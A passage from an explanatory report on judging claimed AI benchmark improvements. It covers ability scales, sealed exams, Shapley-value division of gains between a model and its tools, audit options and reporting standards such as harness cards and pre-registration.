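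Kearns tested the method by leaving out one task at a time and predicting the top fifth of the scores on that task. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. The improvement over the rival method isn't statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single task.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead rated questions by what they demand. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people (average correlation 0.86). A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher. Llama-3.1-405B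 had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

This number doesn't depend on which other models were in the study. Adding harder questions would lower the model's average score but should hardly change this number. One scale also rates how unlikely a question is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, which helps account for memorisation, but GPT-4o judges this without checking any model's training data.

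Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. The prediction was higher for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure 84% of the time on new questions from familiar tasks, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks, compared with 50% for guessing. The ratings therefore still help predict success on unfamiliar benchmarks, though less accurately than on familiar ones.

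These methods can't distinguish ability from a strategy that raises every score. All 19 tasks in Kearns's data are multiple choice, so a model that became better at ruling out options could improve on all of them. The statistical model would count that improvement as ability, because the error term captures only what is specific to one task. Adding harness terms, as in the item-response model for agents, separates out only recorded influences. Exposing the strategy requires tests where it doesn't help, such as free-response questions.

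### Sealed exams

Cruz and Aji propose an exam that would prevent memorisation instead of detecting it afterwards. The organisers would publish the rules, the scoring method and the limits on time and length, but keep the questions and task types secret. Developers would have to freeze their models before the exam, and the organisers would run them all in the same harness. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the encrypted questions would let outsiders check later that nobody had changed them. After the exam, the organisers would release the questions and the grading code.

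Freezing the models also stops developers from submitting whichever version happens to score best. Cruz and Aji cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, which found that developers had tested up to 27 private versions of a model before releasing one. Keeping the task types secret makes it harder to train for the test, though a model trained on many formats will still have an advantage.

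The questions can be used only once, because their release makes them available for training. A developer that runs its model on its own servers could also record them during the exam. Each new exam therefore needs new questions, and a higher average score may only mean that the new questions are easier. Rerunning the previous year's frozen models on the new exam would show whether it is easier, as long as developers keep those models available.

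## Combining the checks into a verdict

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores 70% on a test where the old one scored 30%. The new model had tools and a large token budget, and the old one had neither. An evaluator has to estimate how much of the 40-point gain came from the model, the tools and the token budget, then decide which of those parts count as evidence of greater ability.

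### Dividing a gain between the model and its aids

Two scores aren't enough for this, so the evaluator also tests the old model with the aids and the new model without them. The numbers are invented. All four runs use the same 500 questions and grader.

| | Bare | With aids | Gain from aids (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 42% | 12 |
| New model | 45% | 70% | 25 |
| Gain from model (points) | 15 | 28 | |

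If the evaluator changes the model first, the score rises from 30% to 45%, and the aids then raise it to 70%, so the model adds 15 points and the aids add 25. If the aids come first, they add 12 points and the model adds 28. Since the data give no reason to prefer either order, the evaluator can average the two, which credits the model with 21.5 points and the aids with 18.5. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

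The two orders disagree because the aids help the new model more than the old one. The size of this interaction is

70 − 45 − 42 + 30 = 13 points

The gain therefore consists of 15 points from the model alone, 12 from the aids alone, and 13 that appear only when the two are combined. The Shapley value splits those 13 points equally between the model and the aids.

An interaction can be due to chance. If the four results on each question were independent, the interaction's standard error would be about 4.3 points with 500 questions and 9.5 points with 100. The results are usually correlated, which tends to make the error smaller. Measuring scores in percentages can also create an interaction, because the same improvement in ability changes a score less near 0% or 100%. Comparing odds, the ratio of right to wrong answers, avoids much of this problem. Here the aids multiply the old model's odds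 by 1.7 and the new model's by 2.9, so the interaction isn't just an effect of the scale.

The evaluator should remove copied answers before dividing the gain. Suppose the transcripts show that four of the new model's 70 points depended on answers it found online, and none of the old model's 42 did. Its corrected score would be 66%, the interaction would fall to 9 points, and the Shapley value would give 19.5 points to the model and 16.5 to the aids.

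Adding a third cause, such as a new harness, means testing eight conditions and averaging over six orderings of the causes. Keeping the harness the same usually takes less work.

### Whether the interaction counts as ability

In the example, the new model uses the aids better. Whether that counts as ability depends on the candidate boundary, Zhu and colleagues' term for the line between the thing being compared and its surroundings.

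If the claim is about unaided ability, the aids are not part of the test, so the new model's gain is 15 points and the interaction is irrelevant.

A claim about working with standard aids rests on comparing 42% with 70%, so the whole 28-point difference counts, including the interaction. Both models had the same tools, and knowing when to run a program or what to search for is part of the work.

If the claim is about the most each model can do, 70% is a lower bound for the new model, but the 28-point gain may overstate the improvement. If the evaluator tuned the aids to the new model, the old one might have scored well above 42% with aids that suited it. The NAAIMES guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), says that finding a model's best performance may require different prompts and settings for each model, but that the grading should always be the same.

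For a claim about a product, all 40 points can count, because a customer whose old assistant had no tools gets the whole improvement. A company that licenses only the model and puts it in its own software may get less.

The Shapley value of 21.5 points does not correspond to any of these claims. It is a reasonable summary for dividing a gain without favouring either order, but the four scores are more useful to a reader with a particular claim in mind.

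The interaction can also come from a good fit between the new model and one set of tools, perhaps because its developer trained it with them. The evaluator can check this by repeating the aided runs with a different search tool and harness. If the old model then scores 43% and the new one 62%, the interaction falls from 13 points to 4, so about 9 points depended on the first set. Those 9 points are a real gain for customers who get that set, but they don't support a claim that the new model is better with tools in general.

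### From findings to a verdict

Once the evaluator has chosen the claim, each part of the gain can receive one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Typical finding | Evidence needed | Commonest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | The new model leads under matched conditions, and the lead carries over to fresh questions | Both models tested with the same aids, budget and grader, on old and fresh questions | Comparing the new model with aids to the old one without them |
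| Ability better shown | The same model scores higher with more time, better prompts or tools the claim allows | Runs with and without the help, a much weaker model as a control, and a sample of transcripts | Crediting the new model with a gain the old one would also have made |
| Artifice | The gain disappears when the evaluator blocks leaks, removes answer options or stops using the key to pick answers | A comparison that removes the shortcut and keeps the difficulty the same | Treating every drop on a changed test as proof of a trick |
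| Undecided | The difference is within the margin of error, or two causes changed together | A description of the run that would settle the question | Taking a lack of evidence for artifice as evidence of ability |

A single gain can be divided among all four verdicts. Suppose the claim is that the new model is better at solving these problems with standard aids. Of the 40 points gained, 12 count as ability better shown, because the old model also gained 12 points from the aids. The four points from copied answers count as artifice.

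The other 24 points are the new model's lead over the old model with aids. On 500 fresh questions, that lead is 19 points. The 5-point drop may be chance, because its standard error is about 3.5 points if exactly one of the two models is right on 35% of the questions in each set. The evaluator can count 19 points as real improvement and leave the other 5 undecided.

### An audit with the weights

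Someone with both models' weights can get all four scores, vary the token budget and harness, force direct answers, and give both models equal practice before the test. Developers can do this with their own models, and anyone with enough hardware can do it with open ones.

Running a model oneself introduces new errors. NAAIMES warns that a faulty chat template or quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, can weaken a model without obvious signs. Zhu and colleagues add that the same weights and input can give different outputs in different inference programs. The evaluator should therefore run a few questions first, check that the results roughly match published scores, and investigate any large difference.

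NAAIMES recommends using three separate sets of items so that lucky settings don't inflate the result. The evaluator explores with two to five items, tunes the settings on 70–80% of the benchmark and reports the score on the remaining 20–30%. NAAIMES calls these percentages a rule of thumb. The number of items in the tuning set usually matters more than the percentage, so a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning. On a small benchmark, the final set may be too small to be useful. If a benchmark has 100 items, a final set of 25 gives a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, which is too large to detect most differences between leading models.

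### An audit with paid access

A customer who pays to use the models can get all four scores if the provider still offers the old model. The customer can also test several budgets, remove answer options and write new questions. If the provider doesn't allow fine-tuning, worked examples in the prompt can partly replace equal practice.

The provider's software is harder to control. The evaluator should record content-filter rejections separately from wrong answers. Two companies may serve the same model with different context lengths or levels of precision. Answers can also vary with how the provider groups requests, even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness from word choice. NAAIMES therefore advises recording the provider and running each question several times.

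The four runs needn't be expensive. Zhang and colleagues spent $215.79 and 261 million tokens on the final runs for their grid of three models and three harnesses. Running GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 in the minimal and full harnesses accounted for about $91 of that.

Budget curves can cost much more. Five runs on each of 100 tasks, with a limit of 10 million tokens per run, could use up to 5 billion tokens. At the average price Zhang and colleagues paid, that would cost about $4,100 for one model. It makes sense to obtain the four scores first and pay for a curve only if many runs hit the limit.

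### An audit from the footnotes

A reader who has only a published score can't run any tests, but can check whether the comparison is fair. They can first look for an older model tested by the same evaluator on the same benchmark, then check the notes to see whether both models had the same tools, budget, number of attempts and grader. With only the 30% and 70% in the example, nobody could work out how much of the gain came from the model.

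Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, reports Humanity's Last Exam scores for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with and without tools (see the earlier table). Fable 5.1 with tools scores 7.2 points higher than Fable 5 without them. Shapley values attribute about 2.2 points of that gain to the new model and 5.0 to the tools. The interaction is −1.9 points, so the tools helped the new model slightly less than the old one, though this difference may be due to chance.

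The notes describe Fable 5.1's runs in some detail. With tools, the model could search, fetch pages and run code. Runs with and without tools had a limit of a million total tokens and did not use context compaction. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had another model check every transcript for copied answers.

If each score in the card comes from a single run of all 2,500 questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of at most about 1.4 points. In that case, Fable 5.1's 3.1-point lead without tools is probably a real improvement on this exam, unless it had memorised more answers. Its 1.2-point lead with tools could be a real improvement or chance. If the claim about the model's ability allows search and code, the 4.1 points it gained from tools mostly reflect ability that the test without tools didn't show.

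### What evaluators should report

A short note can give a reader most of what these audits need. For the invented example, it might read:

> The new model solved 66% of 500 questions (standard error 2.1 points) after we marked copied answers wrong, and 70% before. It made one attempt per question, in version 2.1 of our harness, with Python and web search. Each run had a limit of 1 million tokens, counting input and output, and 3% of runs reached it. The score was 61% at 250,000 tokens and 64% at 500,000. The old model scored 42% under the same conditions. Without tools, the new model scored 45% and the old model scored 30%.

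If the system makes several attempts, the note should also include the number of attempts and how the system chooses the final answer. Hariri and colleagues want the cost to include discarded attempts and any model that scores them. The note should also include the share of runs that reach the token limit. In Hariri and colleagues' tests of gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, 16% of responses at high effort hit the limit of 81,920 tokens, compared with none at low effort.

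Several groups have proposed fuller standards:

| Standard | What it covers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Harness card (Zhang and colleagues) | Limits, tools, context, retries, logs, checks and permissions | Doesn't show whether the harness affected the result |
| Evaluation profile (Hariri and colleagues) | How often repeated attempts succeed | Doesn't show whether the system can pick the right attempt |
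| AISI's elicitation protocol | Baselines, pilot studies, prompts, tools and failed experiments | Guides researchers more than readers |
| NAAIMES guidance | Purpose, settings, separate test data, logs and uncertainty | Excludes agents and the interpretation of results |
| NIST's draft AI 800-2 | Objectives, running the test, and analysis and reporting | Voluntary |

The harness card is the most useful of these for agents. For their full harness, Zhang and colleagues list the step limit, the size of the context and the three tries allowed after a failed tool call, among other settings. A card can't replace the code, since an entry such as "self-checking" doesn't tell anyone what instructions the model received. They also propose testing at least two models in two harnesses and reporting a statistic for the interaction:

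partial eta squared = SS(interaction) / (SS(interaction) + SS(error))

The statistic, which is based on sums of squared differences (SS), is about 0.92 out of 1 when calculated from the paper's own run-level scores. This high value overstates the evidence that harnesses affect models differently, because the error term reflects only the small differences between two runs on the same 100 tasks. Other tasks might have given a different pattern, so the statistic needs a margin of error that covers the choice of tasks.

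For each threshold t, the evaluation profile gives the share of questions on which at least t of k attempts are correct, so it can distinguish models with the same average score. Suppose two models average 40%, but one always solves the same 40% of questions and no others, while the other has a 40% chance on every question. With five attempts per question, the first model gets at least one right answer on 40% of questions, and all five are right on those questions. The second gets at least one right answer on 92% of questions and five on 1%. In Hariri and colleagues' SuperGPQA results, which cover 80 attempts at each of 3,600 questions, gpt-oss-20b at high effort never answered 650 questions correctly and always answered 341 correctly.

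AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the work before the final run. Researchers set a baseline, run a pilot, fix obvious failures and record what helped and what didn't. These records matter because a score chosen from 50 configurations is more likely to be inflated by luck than one from the first configuration tried. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

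Official guidance is still developing. NIST published its draft on benchmark evaluations in January 2026 and accepted comments until the end of March. For a companion report on uncertainty, AI 800-3, NIST analysed 22 AI models on three benchmarks, using statistical methods to estimate how hard each question is and how accurate an AI model would be on similar questions. In November, NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies measure how much AI helps people do a task, which is closer than a benchmark score to what many practical claims are about.

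### What laboratories have reason to withhold

Laboratories have some good reasons for withholding details. Publishing full transcripts can reveal private test questions, which later models may memorise. Detailed reasoning can help competitors train their models, and instructions that bring out a dangerous skill can help attackers. Zhang and colleagues add that companies have little incentive to describe their harnesses fully because they compete on them.

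Companies also benefit from showing only their best results. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval* (2026), list several ways to do this, such as omitting benchmarks on which a model did badly or choosing the most flattering metric. They found that recent system cards from some of the largest developers gave very little information about why the reported benchmarks were chosen or whether other results were left unpublished.

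Carro and colleagues propose that evaluators register their plans before testing, as researchers do for clinical trials, and explain any later changes. A company could still run private tests first, but it would find it harder to drop a benchmark after seeing the score. The plan can still allow elicitation, with many prompts on the tuning questions and a single run on the final set.

Trade secrets don't justify omitting the token limit, the number of attempts, the rule for choosing an answer or the standard error, because these reveal little that a competitor could copy. A company that needs to keep its transcripts private can still publish these details and let an outside evaluator inspect the rest.
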